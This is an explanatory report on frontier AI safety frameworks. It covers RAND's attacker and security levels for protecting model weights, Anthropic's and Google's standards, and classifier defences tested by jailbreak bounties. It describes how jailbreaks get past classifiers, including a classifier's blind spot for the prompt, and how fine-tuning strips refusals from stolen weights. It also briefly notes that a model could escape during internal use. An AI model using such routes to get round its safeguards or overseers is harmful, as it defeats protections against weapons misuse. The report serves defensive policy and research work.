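# Separate security and deployment standards for frontier AI models

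## Two ways a dangerous capability can reach an attacker

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, many of these companies have published frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models acquire dangerous abilities. Most of the frameworks include a security standard, which sets how well the developer must protect the model from theft, and a deployment standard, which sets how well the developer's products must resist people who try to use the model for harm. Decoupling means setting the two standards separately, so that a framework can put them at different levels for the same ability or require one earlier than the other.

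An example shows why a developer would want separate security and deployment standards. Suppose a new model could help a person with an undergraduate science degree and no experience of weapons to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to stronger safeguards for a model with nearly this ability, namely one that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A capability threshold is an ability level like this one, which a developer sets in advance as the point where stronger safeguards become mandatory.

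To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, a developer estimates its uplift, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from the model over what they could do without it. The comparison is needed because a student can already learn a good deal about pathogens from textbooks and search engines. Anthropic compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model against what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that the attacker has funding, up to a year to spend, and no specialised expertise at the start, and it admits that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons refers to the tools available in 2021, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025),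 a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Fixed baselines like these keep newer rival models out of the comparison. Anthropic (2023) argued that including rivals would lead to a race to the bottom, because each company could point to the dangers of the others' models to excuse its own.

The model in the example has crossed its threshold. An attacker who wants to use the dangerous capability can reach it in two ways.

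### Asking the deployed model

Most people use a model through a chat application or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The model runs on computers that the developer or a partner company controls, so customers receive its answers but not a copy of the model. An attacker's simplest option is to open an account and ask the model for help.

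To prevent misuse, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models that score what users type and what the main model writes back. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model past such safeguards, for instance by disguising the request as something harmless. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next, which limits their use in a weapons project, where the attacker needs help at every stage of a long piece of work. A universal jailbreak, which reliably gets past the safeguards across many harmful requests, is much more serious because it gives an attacker nearly the same help as a model with no safeguards.

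Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, and in the entry for October 2024 the company set out a plan for four layers of defence against this kind of misuse:

- controls on access, so that a vetted laboratory could work under different restrictions from the general public;
- classifiers that rescore a reply while the model is still producing it, and can intervene before the reply is complete;
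- a slower check after the event, in which a small, cheap model might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one;
- a procedure for finding new jailbreaks, retraining the classifiers on them and, where no patch is ready, adjusting the model's prompt in the meantime.

Every one of the four assumes that the attacker's words pass through Anthropic's systems, or those of a partner.

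"Deployment" here includes internal use as well as public release. Anthropic counted misuse by its own staff, whether malicious or compromised by someone else, among the risks of deployment, and its later deployment standards also cover employees. An employee who asks an internal copy of the model a weapons question is using it as an outside customer would, but possibly with fewer filters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that internal tools can be less restricted than the products it sells.

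### Taking the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The weights are stored in files, and weight theft, or exfiltration, is the unauthorised copying of those files out of the developer's control. The thief might be an outside hacker, an employee, or an intelligence service with the money and patience for an effort lasting years. A security standard specifies which of these the developer must be able to keep out.

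A thief who steals a model's weights also gets its refusal training, because that training is part of the weights. The thief can remove it cheaply by fine-tuning, a short round of additional training on chosen examples that can teach the model to comply where it had learned to refuse. Anthropic judged that safety training could "almost certainly" be fine-tuned away for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. The policy document containing this judgement reports no experiment to support it, but the judgement goes against the company's own interest, and other developers make the same assumption. Google gives the possible removal of safeguards as its reason for protecting the weights of models that reach a dangerous level. The classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so a thief can copy the main model without them and has no reason to run them.

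The possibility of theft also affects how developers measure dangerous abilities. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would look harmless in a test, but a thief could soon remove the refusals. Anthropic therefore assumes that both jailbreaks and theft are possible and tests versions of the model without safety mechanisms that could hide its abilities, after at least basic fine-tuning to make it follow instructions and refuse less. To test the deployed product, the company has experts try to extract dangerous help from the model with its safeguards switched on, a practice called red-teaming. A model with dangerous abilities should fail the capability test but pass the product test if its deployment safeguards work.

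### Why the safeguards against one route do little against the other

If a developer builds excellent classifiers to filter its product but leaves the weight files on a poorly guarded server, a thief can copy the weights and run the model without the classifiers. The developer then has no account to ban and no log that could help an investigator find the thief, and its patches for newly discovered jailbreaks don't reach the stolen copy. According to METR, deployment mitigations work only while the weights are securely in the developer's possession. Magic, a developer of coding models, reached the same conclusion in its own policy and therefore said it would put particular emphasis on information security.

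An attacker can also use a dangerous capability without stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for protecting weights include approval by more than one person before anyone accesses them, permissions that expire, fake weight files that raise an alarm when opened, and regular office sweeps for listening devices. None of these measures screens customers' questions. A paying user has legitimate access to the model's answers, and with a universal jailbreak can draw on the dangerous capability until the developer notices.

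Stealing a model's weights removes its deployment safeguards, whereas a jailbreak leaves the security of the weights intact. A developer can patch a jailbreak and close the attacker's account, but it cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights. This is a fair argument for putting weight security first. Microsoft does so in the policy that METR compared, which describes securing its models as the first priority of its framework.

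A jailbreak, however, is likely to reach more attackers than theft. Few people can steal the weights of a well-defended model, and a thief may keep the copy to himself. Once somebody posts a jailbreak online, it works for anyone with an account until the developer fixes it. Anthropic used this reasoning in May 2025, when it took sophisticated insiders off the list of attackers that its security for such models had to stop. Its concern at this threshold was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, and it held that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. That is plausible if a thief keeps the weights private, but less so if he publishes them, since anyone with suitable hardware would then have an unguarded model permanently. Anthropic did not estimate how likely publication would be.

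A jailbreak is the more realistic route for the student with a science degree, because he is unlikely to be able to break into a data centre. A developer that protects only the weights leaves that route open. But he might also benefit from someone else's break-in, so a developer that protects only its product is betting that nobody able to steal the weights will ever pass them on.

### From use and possession to separate standards

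The distinction goes back to the first policy of this type, which Anthropic adopted in September 2023, drawing on a proposal from METR (then called ARC Evals). The policy separated "deployment risks", which arise from "active use" of a model, from "containment risks", which arise "from merely possessing" it. Its examples of containment risks were a thief using a stolen model to help produce weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping while the company uses it internally. Its summary table had one column for the containment measures Anthropic needed in place to store the weights and another for the deployment measures it needed in place before anyone, inside or outside the company, could use the model.

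The rows of the table were AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the company's models at the time. Anthropic did not think that merely possessing one of these models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it promised to guard the weights anyway as valuable intellectual property. The model in the example would have been at the next level, ASL-3.

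The 2023 scheme distinguished containment measures from deployment measures but raised both together. A model qualified for ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Either finding triggered both sets of measures, even though a model that can copy itself and a model that can explain a pathogen do not obviously need the same protections.

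Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, loosened this by defining ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures for training and deploying models safely. According to Anthropic's change log, the term had previously also referred to models. The change was smaller than that suggests, because a footnote in the 2023 policy already described an ASL as primarily a set of safety measures and "ASL-3 model" as a convenient colloquialism. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes the levels in the first version as the required mitigations.

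Separating the standards became useful in practice because Anthropic, in the same revision, also made each capability threshold a separate item with its own list of required safeguards. That list could include one standard and leave out the other. By May 2025, Anthropic stated that reaching a threshold need not mean raising both standards. For example, its table required the ASL-3 Security Standard, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By then, "containment" had become "security", and its meaning had narrowed a little. The 2025 definition covers theft and tampering by malicious actors, and no longer includes a model escaping by itself, which was one of the two original examples.

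Anthropic no longer prescribes ASLs for future models, but its current policy still considers harm through both "usage of product surfaces" and "theft of model weights". Most other developers also separate the two. METR compared the twelve published policies in December 2025 and found that all of them contained deployment mitigations. Eleven, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, also covered the security of the weights. The exception was the policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company. Google kept security and deployment as its two categories of mitigation when it revised its framework in April 2026.

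## Security standards: which attackers must be kept out

A security standard for model weights means little until the developer names the attackers it should stop, because a server that keeps out a hobbyist may fail within days against an intelligence service. The developer then lists the ways those attackers could reach the weights, adds controls to block them, and has skilled testers attack the result. The choice of attackers largely determines the rest of this work, including its cost.

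The common reference for this work is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research institute RAND. It sets out a scale with five categories of attacker and five matching levels of protection, based on the published record of past attacks and interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

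### Five sizes of attack

RAND sorts attackers into categories called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), based on how many people take part in a single operation, how long they work and how much they can spend. The table follows the full definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas.

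| Category | People and time | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
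| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state infrastructure and legal cover | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The categories describe operations, so the same organisation can fall into different ones. A strong hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks thousands of companies at random, but may count as OC3 when it spends months on one target. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, who work in quite different ways. RAND put them together because defending against either costs roughly the same, although the two defences only partly overlap.

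Each security level, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can withstand the attacker category with the same number. The claims get weaker at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state institutions. RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

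Even a high chance of stopping one operation may not be enough over several years. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though they spread them over many targets. If a developer's defences stopped 95% of such operations (an invented figure) and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. RAND makes the same point about its own estimates, which are for a single operation.

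### The routes to the weights

RAND counted 38 distinct ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others use suppliers, physical access to the machines, or people whom the attacker bribes, extorts or places in a job at the company. The most extreme are an armed break-in and a military takeover. Five are specific to AI. In two of these, model extraction and model distillation, the attacker tries to reconstruct or imitate the model without touching the files.

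A developer that blocks 37 of the 38 attack vectors may still lose its weights through the last one. The theft of data from LastPass, a password storage company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Extra copies of the weights create a similar problem because a thief will look for the least protected one. RAND's near-term recommendations therefore begin with developing a comprehensive threat model and include moving all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems.

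To decide which controls belong at which security level, RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each route was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with basic protection. A control against a given route then goes into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them. In the report's summary, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) put the number at about a dozen.

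These scores are rounded averages of opinion, and opinions varied much more about states than about criminals. There is reason to think the scores for states are too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse their tools, so an additional attack is cheap even when the tools were expensive to develop.

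### What the levels contain

The levels are cumulative, and RAND gives a list of controls, called a benchmark, for each. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of practices that are standard at any careful company: prompt software updates, encryption, hardware keys for logging in, guarded data centres, and weights that are never copied from the company's servers to laptops. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

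At SL3, the developer must assume that the attacker already has some access. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them hard, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company sets traps for intruders and runs a programme to detect insider threats. It also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives the team access to its designs and code. It needs two independent layers of security, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights.

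SL4 requires four such layers, and the company can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Physical devices limit how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which uses special processors to shield the weights even while a model is running, but in 2024 it judged the technology not yet ready for production. SL5 requires eight layers, a storage network with no outside connection, supervision for everyone who enters, and the same protection as top-secret government information.

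In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that no off-the-shelf product could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Nevo and colleagues suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies. It did not call SL4 impossible, but the experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about what SL4 and SL5 would require. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Whether a company can be said to have reached SL4 therefore depends a good deal on which experts one asks.

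### Work on the higher levels since 2024

Most of the new work on the top of the scale has focused on SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit formed in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In a conference talk that May, Thiergart (2025, in *Security*) described a group of around 40 people who wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. The group's technical side has since grown to 100 people, and the target is 2028 or 2029.

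In March 2026 the group published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. A company that has these ready should be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but one that waits until it needs SL5 can't build them in time.

The draft describes a network that has no outside connections and may span several buildings. It contains "weight enclaves", each within one building. Only systems that need direct access to the weights to train, run or study a model operate in an enclave, and they run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if every other measure fails. People have to carry anything over the limit on encrypted drives.

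Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they have not solved. They don't know whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states. The AI chips now on sale are also not secure enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack. The draft is version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues invite evidence that would change the requirements.

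The US government's standards agency, NIST (2026), devoted a session of a workshop on AI data centres to security standards, with a talk on the SL5 draft and one by a RAND researcher on SL3. NIST has also released its own draft on the subject, which offers basic recommendations and an analysis of gaps in current protection, according to the law firm briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). RAND has also turned to protecting research ideas, which a thief can memorise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five more levels for these, and note that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas.

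### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, contains the best-known security standard that a developer has written for itself. To meet it, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company listed the attackers by type instead of using OC numbers.

It covered politically motivated hackers, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack broadly with known techniques. State programmes that single out Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build attacks on zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Some state hacking was therefore in scope and some was not. RAND's categories divide state hacking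 in much the same way, based more on the effort behind an operation than on who runs it.

Anthropic justified the exclusions by saying it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to these groups' ability to do harm. A state weapons programme with its own experts has little to gain from a model that helps beginners, so keeping that state out matters less. This argument, like the one for leaving sophisticated insiders out of the standard, assumes that the thief does not share the weights.

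A footnote, which Anthropic revised in the same version, limits the entry for employees to "basic" insiders, whom it defines as people without access to the systems that process the weights. The standard does not cover employees who have such access or can request it for a limited time, or those whom a foreign state has compromised. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, and the ASL-3 standard requires less protection against that person than SL3 does.

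Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria.

- **Threat modelling.** It had to work out how the attackers in scope could reach the weights, with the help of a public catalogue of hacking techniques called MITRE ATT&CK, and plan how to keep the analysis up to date.
- **Security frameworks.** It had to follow established industry guidance, RAND's report included, and extend it where needed. This covers barriers around the weights, checks on the software and hardware that go into building a model, monitoring, and traps for intruders.
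- **Audits.** It had to plan for independent checks of its threat analysis, for sampling to see whether the controls work in practice, and for periodic attacks by well-known expert testers, and to report the findings to its management.
- **Third-party environments.** It had to document how a model would meet the other criteria on a partner's computers, where the safeguards might differ.

The second criterion includes an estimate that the standard would require roughly 5–10% of Anthropic's employees to work on security or closely related tasks. This is the only quantity in the four criteria, and it measures effort, not protection. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, had to judge whether the controls were good enough and renew their approval at least once a year.

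The controls that Anthropic has disclosed for meeting the standard include two-person authorisation, limits on outgoing data, and binary allow-listing.

Under two-person authorisation, a hacker who has taken over one person's account or a dishonest employee still needs a second person to approve access to the weights. This gives some protection even against the insiders the standard doesn't cover, unless two of them work together.

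Limits on outgoing data exploit the size of model weights, which are far larger than text. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy institute's report that draws on input from 21 experts, weights that run to terabytes are impossible to memorise and hard to move out unnoticed, unlike algorithms or ideas. If a company capped the traffic leaving a secure area at one megabyte per second, a thief would need a million seconds, or more than eleven days, to take one terabyte. That would give monitoring staff time to notice the transfer, which would use the whole allowance throughout. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others considered them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

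Binary allow-listing lets company computers run only the programs, or binaries, that the company has approved in advance. This usually blocks malicious software that arrives by email. RAND lists strict application allow-listing at SL4, along with a hardware-enforced version of the limit on outgoing data. Anthropic has adopted versions of some measures that RAND associates with stopping states, although Anthropic's standard does not claim to stop a state that targets the company.

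### Google's "Security level 2+" and OpenAI's controls

Google's framework uses RAND's numbers for its security levels. Version 3.1, from April 2026, defines "Security Level 2+" as RAND's SL2 with additional measures against insider threats and well-resourced outside attackers who do not work for a state. These measures include, for example, a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on people with sensitive access, checks of the training data for signs of tampering, tests that simulate well-resourced hackers, and staff who look for intruders around the clock.

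These additional measures address attackers in RAND's OC3 category, but Google does not call the result SL3. It reserves that label for a level that may add controls to prevent any one person from acting alone, to harden the infrastructure and to stop data from leaving. Its examples for Security level 4 also include isolating the weights and reducing the number of points an attacker could target. The two-person rule and data limits that Anthropic has disclosed look more like Google's level 3 than its 2+.

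According to a footnote in Google's framework, its security level numbers refer to RAND's security goals and principles, not to RAND's lists of concrete measures. The footnote quotes RAND's statement that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google's approach is reasonable, since attacks change quickly and it expects its measures to change with them. But it means an outsider can't use RAND's list for SL2 to check what Google has done. RAND warned that a company may follow a very flexible framework and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one can distract a company from its particular weaknesses.

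OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) organises its security requirements by type of control. For models that reach its "High" threshold, it lists threat modelling, defence in several layers, access management, secure software development and supply chains, operational security, and auditing. Most of this overlaps with Anthropic's criteria, but Anthropic also lists the groups of attackers that its security is meant to keep out.

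Anthropic's ASL-3 and Google's 2+ are similar in practice. At this level, both companies aim to stop criminals and some insiders, but neither promises to keep out a capable state that has decided to steal the weights.

### What each step up costs

If higher security had no downsides, every developer would choose SL5 for every model and the levels would be unnecessary. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but still considers security above level 2+ probably unwarranted for such a model, partly because of "the resulting costs to innovation". It recommends level 4 for models that could do the work of its own AI researchers, while accepting that the downsides may be substantial.

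Much of the burden comes from restricting who can work with the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. AI researchers often need to work directly with trained models, for example to fine-tune them or examine their internal workings, so a small access list means that most researchers wait for someone else or do without. RAND proposes a restricted interface that lets many people use the weights without being able to copy them. This reduces the burden, but the interface takes work to build and won't allow every experiment researchers want to run.

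RAND expects SL4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. In RAND's example, a company may not connect an outside device to its isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in its product. The SL5 Task Force's draft would also cap how much data can leave each enclave, which may make training across distant sites infeasible because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train separately and exchange their results once a day on physical drives.

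Customers create a further difficulty because they reach a model through the internet and expect it to be available at all times. RAND therefore exempted models in production from complete isolation and called for new hardware to protect them. The Task Force's draft assumes a company that earns less from selling access to its model than from using it internally to automate AI research. Such a company could isolate its model and lose few sales, but a chat application with millions of users cannot run on a disconnected network.

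Detecting and stopping intruders also becomes more expensive at this scale. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring tools that work in ordinary offices may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. Shutting down part of the centre to contain a possible break-in wastes computing time, so staff have a reason to hesitate.

High security can also make a company less open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest levels of protection for research ideas to be a small burden and the third a noticeable one. The fourth and fifth would probably change how the organisation operates, with isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect the burden to be heavier for ideas than for weights, because ideas are shared in conversations and documents, while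 weights are files that a company can lock up. A company can avoid some of the loss of openness by guarding its weights more strictly than its ideas, though anyone who steals the weights may also learn some of the techniques behind them.

RAND doesn't estimate how much any of its levels would slow research, and its experts' estimates differed widely. Companies' argument that the burden would be too great is plausible, but they would bear that burden themselves, which is a reason to want estimates from someone else. Some of the work must also start long before a dangerous model exists. The Task Force wants companies to put up suitable buildings and influence chip design now, but delay the daily restrictions until a model needs them. A company that also delays the work on buildings and chips will not have SL5 available when it decides that the burden is justified.

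## Deployment standards: how hard misuse must be

RAND could grade the security of model weights by type of attacker because thieves differ so much in money, time and skill. People who misuse a product are harder to rank. A hobbyist and a state-funded team use the same chat window, and a hobbyist who copies a jailbreak from the internet can get as much out of the model as the expert who devised it. Deployment standards therefore tend to specify the result that safeguards must achieve. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, requires the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

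It is hard to say in advance how robust a model's safeguards must be. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers vary and look for the weakest point. Their organisation, FAR.AI, which tests AI models' safeguards, defined only a minimum standard, which is that a model should have the defences that several developers already use against widely available jailbreaks. A model that meets this standard may still be insecure.

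Anthropic numbered its deployment standards, but version 2.2 of its policy defines only two. The ASL-2 standard is a list of ordinary precautions that an auditor could check off: Anthropic publishes a description of each major model, enforces a usage policy, trains its models to refuse harmful requests, screens the data that customers use for fine-tuning, and pays a bounty for universal jailbreaks. The company said it wanted to adapt its ASL-3 safeguards as its understanding improved, so that standard instead lists claims that the company must prove. Anthropic left the ASL-4 standard for a future update.

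### The seven criteria of ASL-3

Anthropic must start with threat modelling. It has to make a convincing case that it has mapped the ways an attacker could use the product to cause a catastrophe, and it must revise this threat model over time.

Defence in depth means a series of safeguards, each meant to catch attempts that got past the others. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attempt in ten (an invented figure). One attempt in a thousand gets past all three if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does if they all miss the same attempts. The criterion doesn't require Anthropic to measure how much the safeguards' mistakes overlap.

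Red-teaming has to show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently from any generally available product, so a jailbreak that works once may be tolerable. The help counts only if it greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". That comparison has no fixed date, unlike the 2023 baseline for the capability itself, so a rival's badly guarded model could arguably make the standard easier for Anthropic to meet.

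The policy doesn't specify how many hours this testing should take, how much access the testers should have, or what the pass mark is. According to a footnote, a principled pass mark would depend on how well Anthropic monitors the product and how quickly it can respond to a jailbreak. This makes sense, because a jailbreak that lasts an afternoon is much less useful to an attacker than one that lasts a year. But it also means that nobody outside the company can say beforehand what result would count as a failure. The footnote adds that a model may be unable to pass once its developer publishes the weights.

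Two criteria concern the period after release. For rapid remediation, Anthropic must show that it would find and fix a jailbreak before an attacker could gain much from it, for example by patching the safeguards, keeping logs and alerting the police. For monitoring, it must specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable, and then review that evidence regularly. Specifying the evidence early makes it harder for a company to excuse a bad outcome afterwards.

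Under the remaining criteria, Anthropic may give trusted users a version with weaker safeguards if other controls provide the same assurance. It must also document how its models meet the standard when they run on a partner's computers. The two people who sign off on weight security also decide whether the company has met these criteria.

### How a classifier stops a reply

The layer that Anthropic has documented most fully is Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The system starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes example questions and answers for each subject. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreak styles,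 so that a classifier trained on them can recognise a forbidden subject even when it is disguised. To cover a new threat, they change the list and generate new examples.

The original system had two classifiers. One read the customer's prompt. The other read the main model's reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after each token it estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. In training, the researchers penalised this classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and the correct label for the whole reply, so it learned to spot a harmful reply from its first words. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut off the reply, though the customer may already have read the opening.

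A classifier with a low threshold for blocking requests stops more attackers, but also more legitimate users, such as chemistry students. A claim about how well a classifier resists attack means little without the share of ordinary traffic it blocks.

### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a bounty programme. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports submitted produced all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine produced more than six.

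The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then trained a system that needed less computing power, with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It blocked 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, whereas the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. Compared with that unguarded model, it refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing power. The bounty hunters never attacked this version, so the practical system was not the one that withstood thousands of hours of human effort.

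To connect the results with real weapons projects, Sharma and colleagues modeled a project in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, which would not hold for an attacker with a universal jailbreak. The researchers present the model only as an illustration.

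Attackers eventually broke the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report four more from further testing, which took 27 hours each on average. One weakness was that the output classifier could not see the prompt, and a reply can look harmless without it.

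Anthropic's researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier" that reads both sides of the conversation. It cost 50% more to run than the first generation. To cut the cost, they added a small classifier that screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. OpenAI also uses two tiers, the first of which checks whether a conversation is about biology.

The newest version, from January 2026, screens traffic with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model already computes as it writes). The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of both scores. The system refuses only 0.05% of traffic, so about 99% of the escalated conversations go ahead. The mistakes of the probe and the larger classifier also overlap less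 than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each is more likely to catch what the other misses.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
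|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The newest system cuts the extra computing substantially, to roughly 1% of what the main model needs, according to Anthropic. Its gain in robustness over the two-stage system is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the two systems were equally robust, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one would not be unusual.

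Testers spent 1,736 hours on the newest system, and none found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The two-stage system had passed the same test in its own bounty programme, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and a determined group may do better.

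Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, and so less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4 that cut its score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a well-resourced attacker could evade the deployed classifiers on three Claude models with little loss of capability. Whether this breaks the ASL-3 standard depends on whether such an attacker counts as "realistic" and how soon Anthropic would notice. Against attackers of this kind, the criteria for monitoring and rapid remediation matter more than the red-teaming result.

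The obstacles that weaker attackers face vary widely by company. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested models from four developers against 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area, such as biology or cyberattacks. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The random search alone found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. The tests excluded methods that refine an attack against the live model, so the results for Claude and GPT are consistent with better-equipped attackers having evaded Claude's classifiers.

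These differences limit what one company's standard can achieve. Someone Claude refuses can open an account elsewhere, and Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could try several companies' models in this way.

### Google DeepMind's levels and the procedure that replaced them

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024) defined four levels for deployment as well as five for security.

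| Level | Security | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary industry controls, such as multi-factor login | Refusal training and filters against general misuse |
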